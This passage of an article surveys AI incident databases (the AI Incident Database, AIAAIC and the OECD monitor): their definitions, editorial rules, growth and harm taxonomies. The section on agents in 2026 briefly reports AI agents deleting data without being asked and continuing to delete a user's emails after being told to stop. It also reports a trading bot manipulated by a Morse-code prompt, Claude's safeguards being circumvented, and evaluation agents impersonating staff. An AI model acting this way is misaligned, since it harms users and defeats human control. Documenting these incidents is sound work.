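In the blog post that announced the change, McGregor and colleagues gave three more examples of issues. One was a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. They considered harm inevitable, presumably because of the other 3%, but it had not happened yet. Another was an article about the risks of deepfakes in online relationships, which qualified because it lacked a specific case. The third was a study of altered street signs that fooled image-recognition software, which qualified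 because nobody had exploited the weakness.

The distinction between issues and incidents follows the one between vulnerabilities and exposures in computer security. McGregor and colleagues also had in mind future laws that might penalize companies for failing to disclose incidents. Under such a law, a company could report a doubtful event as an issue, perhaps in return for a waiver, and leave the classification for later.

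If the checkpoint's software misidentified people every day and somebody reported every case, each one would arguably be a separate incident, and a small team of editors could not keep up. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Variants take less work to process, and each gets its own number after the incident's number. The full identifier starts with a label for the database that issued it, in case countries or companies set up their own databases. McGregor wrote in 2026 that this network of databases had not developed as he hoped, partly because companies fear creating evidence for lawsuits.

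The 2022 paper reworded the main definition as well. An incident became "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". "Implicated" is a weaker requirement than "caused", and "alleged" means the editors don't have to establish that the harm happened. This standard is realistic for a small organization that works mostly from news stories. It also lets the editors record an incident based on a lawsuit before a court has tested any of the claims. Incident 1387, for example, rests on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a Colorado man's suicide. Readers have to notice words like "allegedly", which appear in a large share of the titles.

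The next revision of the definition, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), was smaller. It specifies harm to "people, property, or the environment". Paeth and colleagues expected the OECD's word "hazard" to become dominant and planned to harmonize their "issues" with it, but the editors still use "issue" two years later.

Paeth and colleagues also described events that editors could not classify using any short definition. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors could treat the scandal as one incident or count each family separately, and the choice would greatly change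 any total.

### The 2026 editors' guide

The current rules are in version 2 of the editors' guide, which came out on October 1, 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for a proposed incident:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
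3. Did the AI help to produce the harmful event?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, that went beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question excludes stories in which AI is only part of the background. If a company collects employees' data for an AI project and then exposes the data through weak access controls, the breach is outside the database's scope because no AI component caused it.

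Editors apply a but-for test for causation, asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. The delivery robot that breaks a woman's wrist at a crossing easily meets this test, since there would have been no collision without the robot. The system doesn't have to be the main cause, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proven that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

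Fraud is a harder case for this test. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an incident in which scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to seek a fake vet payment from a Florida couple. The scammers could have told the same story with a photograph edited by hand. Whether that harm would have been "substantially the same" depends on how specifically one describes the scam. The editors evidently describe it very specifically, since they accept many cases like this. This is defensible because image generators make such scams cheaper and more convincing, but it lets in almost any crime committed partly with AI.

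#### Near harm

An event counts as near harm if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard contained it. A voice-cloning scam also counts as near harm if, for example, a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send the fraudster money, provided a source documents the attempt and the intervention.

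The delivery robot's near miss qualifies because a bystander pulled the woman clear. If a backup sensor had stopped the robot just short of her instead, the event probably would not qualify, even though the camera software failed in the same way. Excluding it makes sense when judging the robot as a whole, since a working backup is part of a safe design, but is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know how often the robot depends on its last safeguard. US aviation rules are stricter, requiring operators to report a flight-control malfunction even if the plane lands safely.

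It is still unclear whether the robot driving through an empty crossing would count as near harm. Paeth and colleagues gave incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as an example of near harm, which they described as behavior that would have caused harm if not for other factors in the environment. An empty street might be such a factor. However, the 2026 guide calls for a credible chain of events leading toward harm, which would be difficult to document with nobody around.

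#### Errors without consequences

Atherton and McGregor say editors should normally reject forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product, because these don't describe an event. Their list of exclusions also includes benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or a private draft. A demonstration that an attack is possible doesn't qualify unless someone exploits the weakness and causes harm or comes close to it. A routine outage doesn't qualify even if thousands of people complain, because the number of complaints doesn't show that anyone suffered more than inconvenience.

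The database also excludes claims about overall patterns that nobody can break down into identifiable events. This looks like a change from 2024, when Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed harms spread thinly across society, such as those from recommendation algorithms. An editor can set aside any of these exclusions for a concrete event that passes the tests for causation and harm. Some rejected material can enter the database as issues.

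Under the database's rules for legal documents, a precedent invented by a lawyer's AI tool is normally not an incident if the lawyer catches it in a draft, but it is if the lawyer files the document in court, even if a correction follows. In incident 1558, for example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. The software may make the same mistake whether or not the lawyer catches it, so the database reflects how well people check AI's work as well as how often AI gets things wrong.

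The harm can be fairly minor. An unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may be enough, but annoyance is not. Some entries are borderline, such as incident 1470, in which an AI agent reportedly completed a programming task that a project had set aside for a new contributor to learn from.

The seven events on Yampolskiy's timeline that involved neither harm nor near harm would probably not meet these rules. The General Problem Solver, Eurisko and the network that saw objects in noise failed in research, apparently without affecting anyone outside it. AlphaGo lost a game, and the assistant that called its user Ambulance gave a wrong answer, which the guide says is usually not an incident if nobody relies on it. The email responder would qualify only if it had harmed someone. Players who met the superweapons in *Elite: Dangerous* may have lost their ships, but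 that is probably closer to ordinary inconvenience.

The other nine would probably qualify. The false nuclear alarm of 1983 should count as near harm, because the duty officer who doubted it was outside the warning system. The boat-racing program and most of the other experiments on Krakovna's list would not qualify, even if they revealed a lot about how AI systems go wrong.

The database also includes events that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would have left out as too ordinary. They mentioned faulty GPS directions, spam filters and autocorrect to show that AI fails all the time. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a navigation system that reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge in Washington state, injuring seven people. Misleading directions are not new, so the event would fail the timeline's rule about first occurrences, but the database lists it as incident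 1367 because people were injured.

#### Misuse

The largest difference in scope is that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker excluded deliberate harm, while Atherton and McGregor include it, even if the AI tool worked as designed. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping views of an incident. For example, an attacker who persuades a customer-service chatbot to hand over someone's account has both misused the chatbot and exploited a security weakness. In slides for NIST, the US standards institute, McGregor suggested that misuse becomes a security incident when a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request.

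In one classification of 100 early incidents on the AI Incident Database's site, 72 were accidents, 24 were unclear and four were "deliberate or expected". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's reports, found that the share of intentional incidents had risen every year since 2021. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the total. The MIT AI Risk Repository notes that a language model classifies the reports, so the exact shares may be off, but the trend fits what the editors describe.

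This change affects comparisons between the database and the timeline, because a rise in incidents may come from software failing more often, from people using working software to commit more crimes, or from both. The MIT tracker also showed that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness had fallen every year since 2021. Failures of the kind Yampolskiy collected may still be growing in number even as their share falls.

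### How the database has grown

The database opened with somewhat fewer than 100 incidents and more than 1,000 reports about them. The number of incidents more than doubled during 2022. McGregor and colleagues expected the growth curve to "soon become vertical" as companies deployed generative models, but the total did not quite double over the next 21 months. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives 759 incidents and over 3,500 reports for September 2024.

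Growth then sped up. In the table below, the figures from October 2025 onward are the highest incident numbers in use. They come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) and later roundups, except the November 2026 figure, which comes from the AI Incident Database's home page. The monthly rates are approximate.

| Date | Incidents, or highest incident number | Added per month since the previous row |
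|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | just under 100 | – |
| December 2022 | just over 400 | 12 |
| September 2024 | 759 | 17 |
| End of October 2025 | 1253 | 37 |
| End of January 2026 | 1361 | 36 |
| End of April 2026 | 1470 | 36 |
| End of July 2026 | 1618 | 49 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 1828 | 60 |

The highest number slightly overstates the total if editors have merged duplicates and retired their numbers. The number of reports is harder to determine. By mid-2026, the top three contributors on the About page's leaderboard, one of which is "Anonymous", had together supplied about 4,700, so the total must be higher.

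Yearly counts have also risen. Wanyoike (2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024 in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, using a figure from the AI Index, an annual report on the field. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that the number of incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

Editors' choices explain part of the recent growth. In 2026 Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and began to search the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. He had searched news from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans in a similar way in the spring and found scams that went back to 2023. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as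 a measure of where or when harm occurs.

Anyone can submit a report to the database, which Booth called crowd-sourced, but the leaderboard lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name, more than half of the total at the time. McGregor had complained that each of the early lists represented one person's view of what a failure was. The database still depends surprisingly heavily on one person, but Atherton follows published rules and links every incident to its sources, so someone who disagrees with a decision can see what it was based on.

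### Scams and agents in 2026

Scams were the largest category in both detailed roundups that Atherton published in May and August 2026. They made up 22 of the 109 new incidents in May's roundup and 27 of the 148 in August's. Their share fell slightly, from 20% to 18%, but the August category also covers the infrastructure behind scams, such as a platform that criminal networks reportedly used.

Most of the scams in the May roundup use a fake video of someone people already trust. Atherton observed that the same template works across borders but needs a familiar local face. In Albania, a video reportedly used the likenesses of an emergency doctor and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. Croatian cases involved the footballer Luka Modrić as well as several less famous people. Many of the fakes advertise treatments for high blood pressure or joint pain, so they could affect people's health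 decisions as well as cost them money.

The number of scams in the database is a poor measure of how much damage they do. Incident 1486, an investment scam network that reportedly operated across 15,500 web domains, counts as one incident, as does the attempt to collect a vet's fee for Hazel the puppy. In incident 1532, a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly featured in a scam that cost an elderly person in Ontario nearly $1 million. The guide also allows editors to record a campaign as one incident and a particular event within it as another, if both are useful to people searching the database.

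The May roundup also noted an increase in failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Atherton put seven incidents in this group. One agent, built with the coding tool Cursor, reportedly deleted a company's production database while working in the company's staging environment, the copy that developers use for testing. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. These are failures in Yampolskiy's sense because the agents did something their users had not asked for. They also caused losses because the agents had permission to delete things.

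Atherton separated these agent failures from five cases of cybercrime and other adversarial use, which he classed as misuse. In one, someone reportedly got around Claude's safeguards and used it to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government. In the August roundup he combined the two categories, which had 11 incidents in total, compared with 12 in May. So the counts don't show a continued rise, although several notable agent cases from late July missed the cutoff.

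In one case from the August group, an X user reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens. The case was close to both misuse and failure, because the user intended the transfer and the bot should not have obeyed. Another agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop.

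Incident 1828, the highest-numbered incident on the home page in mid-November, also involves agents. During an evaluation run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, the agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The guide normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, but these agents had reached a real website and real employees.

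## The AIAAIC repository

Charlie Pownall started his list in June 2019, about a year and a half before the AI Incident Database opened. He is a UK-based adviser on reputation and communications with a special interest in AI, according to DeepAI's *Charlie Pownall*. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reports that the list began as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource.

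Pownall's list had a reason to be broad from the start. Someone who advises companies on their reputations has to think about any AI story that makes people angry, even when the system works and people object to what it does. The AI Incident Database's *Travaux connexes*, a French page of related work, calls the list "AI and Algorithmic Incidents and Controversies", probably an earlier name. Pownall later added "automation", which fits the same initials.

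Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, reported that the repository had over 850 entries. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), a group of sixteen that includes Pownall, reported more than 1,500 in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. Those entries were drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal, research and other reports. The repository was then about twice the size of the AI Incident Database, but the totals are not directly comparable because AIAAIC also includes controversies. It also has pages on AI systems such as GPT-4 and datasets such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to a description by Jeremy Singer-Vine that beSpacific reposted.

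The repository is independent of government and industry, and volunteers do much of the work. Anyone can read it on the web or copy the spreadsheet. In July 2024 the terms on AIAAIC's front sheet allowed people to adapt and redistribute the data, but only "Premium members" could see the column on impacts, which is the most relevant one for studying harm. The sheet described this access as free, so membership may not have cost anything.

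### Controversies, algorithms and automation

AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, is open to anything "driven by or relating to" these technologies. "Relating to" is a looser test than the AI Incident Database's "implicated", and much looser than asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The form uses the same questions for incidents and controversies, so submitters don't have to decide which they are reporting.

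AIAAIC is particularly interested in events that result in demonstrable harm, and in cases where people think secrecy about a system or its management contributed to a controversy or backlash. The secrecy can be "actual or perceived". A controversy can therefore qualify even if nobody has shown any harm and the system has no fault.

The repository has an entry on AI speed cameras, for example, because people criticized them as an invasion of drivers' privacy. The critics objected to what the cameras were designed to do. Yampolskiy's rules would exclude this case because the cameras did what their designers wanted. If wheelchair users campaigned against the delivery robot that waits on a curb ramp, as programmed, it would also become a candidate for AIAAIC.

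"Algorithmic" and "automation" also extend the scope to programs that many people would not call AI. For example, a program that applies a fixed formula to decide who gets a housing benefit is an algorithm and automates a decision, but it has not learned anything from data. If the formula is wrong, a family can still lose the benefit just as easily as if a neural network had turned them down.

The wider scope is also practical, because outsiders often can't find out how a system works and companies have little reason to tell them. If editors accepted only machine learning, they would have to establish whether a system used it before recording that a family had lost its benefits. However, researchers who want to study AI specifically have to filter the entries themselves.

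### One dispute, from event to record

The repository includes a case from 2024, when more than 56,000 parents opposed the South Korean government's plan to introduce AI textbooks that would personalize lessons. They worried about children's development and over-reliance on AI, and the government delayed the plan. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), by University of Waterloo researchers, analyzes 202 cases, including this one.

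Someone submitting this case would have to give their real name, describe what happened and say when it happened or "escalated". They would also have to say where it began and where it spread, which someone managing a scandal would want to know. AIAAIC requires the name of the organization behind the technology, a description of the actual or potential impact, and links to trusted coverage, but the system's name is optional. Reviewers then check the submission against the criteria in the repository's user guide.

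The finished record is short. The table shows it for the textbook case, with illustrative wording in the AIAAIC fields that Turri and Dzombak listed in 2022.

| Field | South Korean textbooks |
|---|---|
| Description | Parents oppose AI textbooks and the government delays them |
| Year | 2024 |
| Country | South Korea |
| Sector | Education |
| Operator | The national government |
| Purpose | Personalized lessons |
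| General issues | Children's development, over-reliance on AI |
| Transparency issues | None obvious |

Each record also has an identification number. Turri and Dzombak found no AIAAIC field for the cause of a harm, and none for deaths or financial cost, which the AI Incident Database recorded through an outside classification scheme. A reader could find every education case in South Korea but could not sort them by what had gone wrong. The textbooks would probably have been hard to classify by cause, since no child had yet been harmed by using them.

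The Waterloo researchers assigned the cause "lack of trust in AI technology", which they grouped with deliberate abuse under human causes. In their scheme, the parents' skepticism caused the incident. This makes sense for a company that regards the protest as the bad outcome, but the parents would presumably blame the textbooks.

### Sixty-nine kinds of harm

By 2023 the repository had become hard to manage with its existing categories, and generative AI was producing new kinds of cases. AIAAIC put out an open call for help with a new taxonomy. More than 25 volunteers joined from June 2023, met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus.

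The volunteers surveyed about 50 users of the repository by email, read earlier taxonomies and consulted human rights charters such as the Universal Declaration. Outside experts commented on a draft of the new taxonomy. Between February and April 2024, the volunteers tested it by classifying 39 incidents from the repository, producing over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds. They rewrote definitions whenever their answers differed.

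Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. *D*ₒ is how much the annotators disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. If they disagreed a fifth as much as chance predicts, alpha is 0.8. A low score can mean that a definition is unclear or that reasonable people interpret an incident differently. The researchers expected the average alpha to rise as the definitions improved but never to reach 1.

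The taxonomy defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. It groups 69 specific harms into nine types.

| Type of harm | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, loss of life |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, trauma |
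| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Lost earnings, monopolization |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, stereotyping |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, damage to critical infrastructure |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, excessive water use |

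The victim can be a person, a group, an organization, a society or the environment, and one definition mentions animals. One incident can involve several harms. For example, a chatbot's bad advice that makes one person ill causes a deterioration in personal health, but if it makes thousands ill, an annotator could also add damage to public health, which belongs to a different type of harm.

Reputational harm is narrower than Pownall's original subject, reputational risk. The definition of lost trust requires a "misleading or unfair" change in how people see someone, so a company that deserves its bad press has not suffered this harm. A list of reputational risks would still track that press.

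The types describe the kind of damage but not its severity. The definition of loss of life covers "suicide, extinction or cessation", so one death and the end of a species would get the same label. This matters little for the cases in the repository, and the working group chose to concentrate on near-term risks and documented harms. But anyone who wanted to pick out the most dangerous cases would need another source.

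#### Actual and potential harm

Annotators label a harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely to happen. The textbooks' effect on children's critical thinking would be a potential harm. A woman's broken wrist after a delivery robot hits her would be an actual harm if a public source reported it.

A near miss fits this scheme badly. If a bystander pulls the woman clear, she isn't injured, so the harm isn't actual. It isn't exactly likely either, because that particular danger has passed. An annotator would probably still choose "potential", which groups a documented near miss with a parent's worry about textbooks.

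The label also depends entirely on news coverage. If a system has hurt people and no journalist has found out, the harm can at most be labelled "potential". Abercrombie and colleagues had good reason to accept this, since volunteers can't investigate 1,500 cases, but it means "potential" covers both harms that haven't happened and harms that nobody has confirmed.

#### Why start with the people affected?

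Abercrombie and colleagues argue that most earlier taxonomies serve policymakers and engineers but leave out the public. People often don't report harm from AI, partly because they don't know what counts as harm or how to complain. Developers have little incentive to report it either, since an admission could bring legal costs and bad publicity. A list of harms in ordinary language might help people recognize when they have been harmed and report it.

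The working group also favors working from the "outside-in". It collected events first and built its categories from the damage people had reported, whereas an engineer might begin with a system's possible weaknesses and fit each reported event to them. Because the categories don't depend on a particular technology, they should still apply when the technology changes. Campaign groups with little money could also use them to record violations without having to design their own.

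These arguments about who should be able to use the taxonomy are persuasive, but it is less clear whether the working group made it usable for those people. Members of the public reviewed drafts, but when the paper came out, nobody outside the group had tried classifying incidents with the taxonomy. Twelve of the sixteen authors had European affiliations, and most were academics. The views of people harmed by AI were represented mainly through news stories that others wrote about them.

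Abercrombie and colleagues called the taxonomy a first version and planned to extend it to causes and risks. They warned that the work had taken hundreds of hours and might not be sustainable. The Waterloo researchers downloaded entries two months after the paper appeared. They still had to select them by broad issue labels such as "privacy", and they complained of inconsistent terminology.

### What 202 entries contained

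Researchers have used the repository to study very different questions. Deborah Raji, who with Dobbe had criticized safety researchers' idea of failure, later worked with other colleagues to build a taxonomy of how AI systems fail, using incidents from AIAAIC. Although the repository records controversies, researchers can pick out the failures and study those.

The Waterloo researchers studied what kinds of privacy and ethics incidents occur, who is responsible and what happens afterward. They chose AIAAIC because it was the largest and most current crowdsourced collection and included most of the AI incidents they found in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. On September 23, 2024, they downloaded the 622 entries dated 2023 or 2024, of which 210 had a privacy or ethics label. They removed 11 duplicates, added six new entries over the following weeks and excluded three that described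 a system without any verified harm, risk or public concern, leaving 202.

Two researchers then read the entries in weekly batches, coded them independently and met to resolve disagreements. They kept only systems that met the European Commission's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer its outputs from its input. This definition excludes some of the algorithmic and automation systems that the repository covers.

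The paper reports a weakness in its sample. The researchers checked 20 random entries that had neither label and found that 12 met their definitions anyway. If the same proportion held for all 412 unlabeled entries, they left out about 250 relevant cases, more than they analyzed. They considered this acceptable because the 12 showed the same patterns as the rest. That may be true of the kinds of incident, but it is weak evidence that the percentages are accurate.

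Fake content, including impersonation and sexual images made without consent, was the most common kind of incident, with 78 cases (39%). In all seven cases that combined such images with harassment, the targets included schoolchildren. Only 20 cases (10%) fell into the group closest to Yampolskiy's idea of a failure, in which an AI system behaved falsely, unexpectedly or disappointingly.

The causes show the same imbalance. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several causes.

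| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations' decisions and policies | 117 | 58% |
| People, including deliberate abuse | 69 | 34% |
| Technical faults and bias | 25 | 12% |
| Developers building in problematic functions | 10 | 5% |
| Governments | 8 | 4% |

The leading organizational cause was a lack of consent or transparency, for example when a company trained a model on users' data without telling them. The sample consists of entries labeled as privacy or ethics cases, so it was bound to underrepresent technical faults. The table would be a poor guide to AI accidents in general, or even to the rest of the repository.

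The researchers found concrete harm in 90 cases (45%) and what they called admonishment in 111 (55%). Admonishment means public backlash, criticism from lawmakers or campaigners, or lost trust. The two groups overlap, so some of the 55% also involved concrete harm. Sanctions or corrections followed in 74 cases (37%), including fines, lawsuits and product changes.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* calls the 45% figure a "notable shift" from earlier work that emphasized harms such as job losses, and suggests that greater scrutiny and stronger regulation might explain it. AIAAIC's inclusion rule is a simpler explanation, because a repository that collects controversies will contain many cases in which the main consequence was controversy, even if AI's harms have not changed. To detect a shift, someone would have to apply the same rule to entries from several periods.

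### Attention and danger

One objection to recording controversies is that they measure how much attention AI gets, and only indirectly how dangerous it is. The Waterloo results partly support this objection. Victims and the general public were the largest source of disclosures, while developers and the organizations using AI each disclosed less than 5% of the incidents. Problems during testing and maintenance were largely missing, as were technical attacks such as model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model. These could be serious, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice them.

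However, the number of entries doesn't measure attention very well either. Attention determines whether a case gets in, but a large controversy then counts the same as a small one. In one case, a facial recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter. She showed three forms of photo identification, but the store still accused her of theft and told her to leave. Her case and the textbook protest, with its 56,000 parents, each count as one incident.

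Attention also contributes to some harms. A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, for example, briefly pushed the US stock market down by 0.26%. This applies to many of the 78 cases of fake content, though the number of people who believe a fake is not the same as the number who later read that it was fake. It applies less to surveillance, where a system that nobody has heard of may be more intrusive than one that has caused a scandal.

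A protest can also be useful evidence before anyone gets hurt. The South Korean parents might have been right about the textbooks, and waiting for test results to find out would have meant letting their children be harmed first. But the entry would look the same if the parents were wrong.

The new taxonomy makes it possible in principle to filter for actual harm, which should help to separate the two. But one of its 69 specific harms is a breach of ethics, values or norms, which the working group defined as an "actual or perceived violation". A widely reported protest is good evidence that people perceive a violation, so an annotator could record the protest itself as proof of an actual harm.

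## The OECD's definitions and its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The OECD wanted to agree on terms before its member countries introduced reporting schemes with incompatible definitions of an AI incident, whereas AIAAIC's volunteers collected events first and worked out their categories afterward. The OECD's experts began work in 2020 and published their definitions in May 2024. The monitor opened in 2023 and now applies those definitions to global news every day, using language models to make the decisions that human editors make at the AI Incident Database.

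### From the 2022 workshops to the stocktaking

*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) describes how the work began. In March 2022, technology companies, banks and an airport operator discussed an OECD incident tracker at a meeting in Singapore. That July and August, nine organizations reviewed a draft definition at two informal workshops. The nine included the European Commission, the US standards institute NIST, the AI Incident Database and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had built one of the database's classification schemes.

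The resulting draft defined an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm to people, property or the environment, including by infringing human rights. The drafters put "allegedly" in brackets before "caused", apparently because they had not decided whether to include it. The AI Incident Database adopted "alleged" in its own definition that year, but the OECD's final definition has no such qualifier.

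One tier covered near misses, events in which an AI system almost caused harm and luck rather than a safety measure prevented it. The database's editors now use nearly the same test for near harm. Another tier covered hazards, situations in which harm was possible but had not yet occurred. This sounds very much like the database's "issues", a name participants had considered along with "candidates" and "potential incidents".

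The two organizations were working on the same problem at the same time, with some of the same people, so it isn't clear which influenced the other. Sean McGregor and CSET's Heather Frase gave feedback on both the stocktaking and the final definitions. Perset and Aranda also thank Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the database's 2022 paper on issues, for initial research and drafting.

Perset and colleagues illustrate the draft tiers with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with a known defect are a hazard. If one of them fails to stop at an intersection, that is a near miss if nobody gets hurt and an incident if someone does. Under this scheme, the delivery robot that drives through an empty crossing would have been a near miss, whereas the AI Incident Database's rules leave that case open.

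The workshop participants wanted to capture near misses but doubted that companies would report them. They thought that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering near misses, and they expected most reports to come from the people harmed, but a near miss harms no one. They also worried that a narrow definition of AI would leave out other decision-making software that can do similar damage, such as the "smart contracts" that trade cryptocurrency automatically.

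For its stocktaking, the OECD reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws from fields such as aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and data protection. Nearly all of them used harm as a starting point, but their terms for it differed. On the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, an event up to level 3 is an "incident" and anything higher is an "accident". An international electrical standard treats an accident as an incident that caused harm. The EU's medical device rules count any malfunction as an incident.

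Perset and colleagues give one reason to prefer "incident" to "accident" for AI, even though in aviation an incident is the milder event. "Accident" suggests that nobody intended the harm, which would be misleading for a deepfake fraud or a hacked system. People working on computer security and groups documenting harm from AI had already settled on "incident".

The stocktaking did not settle how severe an incident must be to count as serious. A threshold is vague without numbers, but any choice of numbers would be arbitrary, and an amount in US dollars would mean different things in different countries.

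### Four kinds of harm and five labels

The OECD says its definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation. In the final version, an AI incident can be a single event, a circumstance or a series of events. An AI system's development, use or malfunction must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
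- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labor rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

These categories cover more than their wording suggests. Perset and Aranda place hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under (c). They place damage to a company's reputation under (d) because they treat it, like financial loss, as harm to property. Election interference falls under (b) in countries that class elections as critical infrastructure and under (d) elsewhere. Two governments could therefore correctly classify the same event under different categories.

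The definitions also sort events by severity and by whether the harm has happened.

| Label | Has harm happened? | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death, or a serious form of any of the four harms |
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four harms |
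| Serious AI hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to an incident |

The OECD has three labels for actual harm but only two for potential harm, so software that might kill one person and software that might overwhelm a country are both called serious hazards. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what "serious" means. They also allow several small incidents to add up to a serious one, which could help classify cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

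#### What came from the EU AI Act

The OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" follows the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" almost line by line. It had to be more general, because the Act refers to obligations under EU law and many OECD members are not in the EU. It also adds labor rights, intellectual property and harm to communities. The definition of an ordinary AI incident has the same four-part structure but a lower threshold. The OECD's digital policy committee approved the definitions on March 14, 2024, the day after the European Parliament adopted the version of the Act that Perset and Aranda reproduce.

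The copied definition includes an awkward phrase: harm to critical infrastructure is serious only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". If an AI system's error blacked out a city for a week and engineers then restored the power, the blackout would not qualify under this part of the definition, which covers power grids, because the disruption was reversible. It might still count as a serious incident if someone died or businesses suffered serious losses.

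The EU's AI Act changed while the OECD was working on its definitions. The European Commission's 2021 proposal counted an event as a serious incident if it led to serious harm, "might have led" to it or "might lead" to it. The March 2024 version requires the harm to have happened. European legislators and the OECD's experts both ended up using "incident" only for actual harm, and the OECD classed events that could have led or could lead to harm as hazards.

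### Where near misses went

Perset and colleagues report that the experts came to agree that near misses belonged under hazards rather than in their own tier, because it is hard to judge objectively when an event has come close to causing harm. Perset and Aranda kept that arrangement in the final definitions.

This is the most important difference between the OECD's record and the AI Incident Database, which counts near harm as an incident. The totals could be made comparable by removing near-harm cases from the database's incidents. Adding the OECD's hazards to its incidents would not make them comparable, because besides near misses, hazards include flaws in a system's design or training, and "AI-related risks" in general, as long as they could lead to an incident.

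The experts were right that it is hard to judge how close an event came to causing harm. But the definition they chose requires someone to decide whether a situation "could plausibly" lead to harm. That is arguably harder, because a near miss at least has a time, a place and a person who was nearly harmed.

CSET's classification scheme handles the problem differently. It rates severity by what happened or nearly happened, so an event that almost kills a few people gets the same rating, "severe", as one that does kill them. Under the OECD's scheme, such a near miss would probably be a serious hazard, a label that records its severity but not that an event took place.

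### Twenty-nine questions about an incident

In February 2025 the OECD followed its definitions with a standard format for reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the monitor, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept 29. Ten appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 added information that the ten did not cover.

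Seven criteria are mandatory:

1. A title
2. A description of the incident
3. How the AI system relates to the incident
4. Information about the person submitting the report
5. Supporting material
6. The severity
7. The type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organization behind it are all optional fields. This makes sense if the aim is to let anyone report, since a person who loses a benefit may not know what software made the decision. But a report without a date can't be used to follow trends. Perset and colleagues expect some national authorities to make more of the fields mandatory, which would help.

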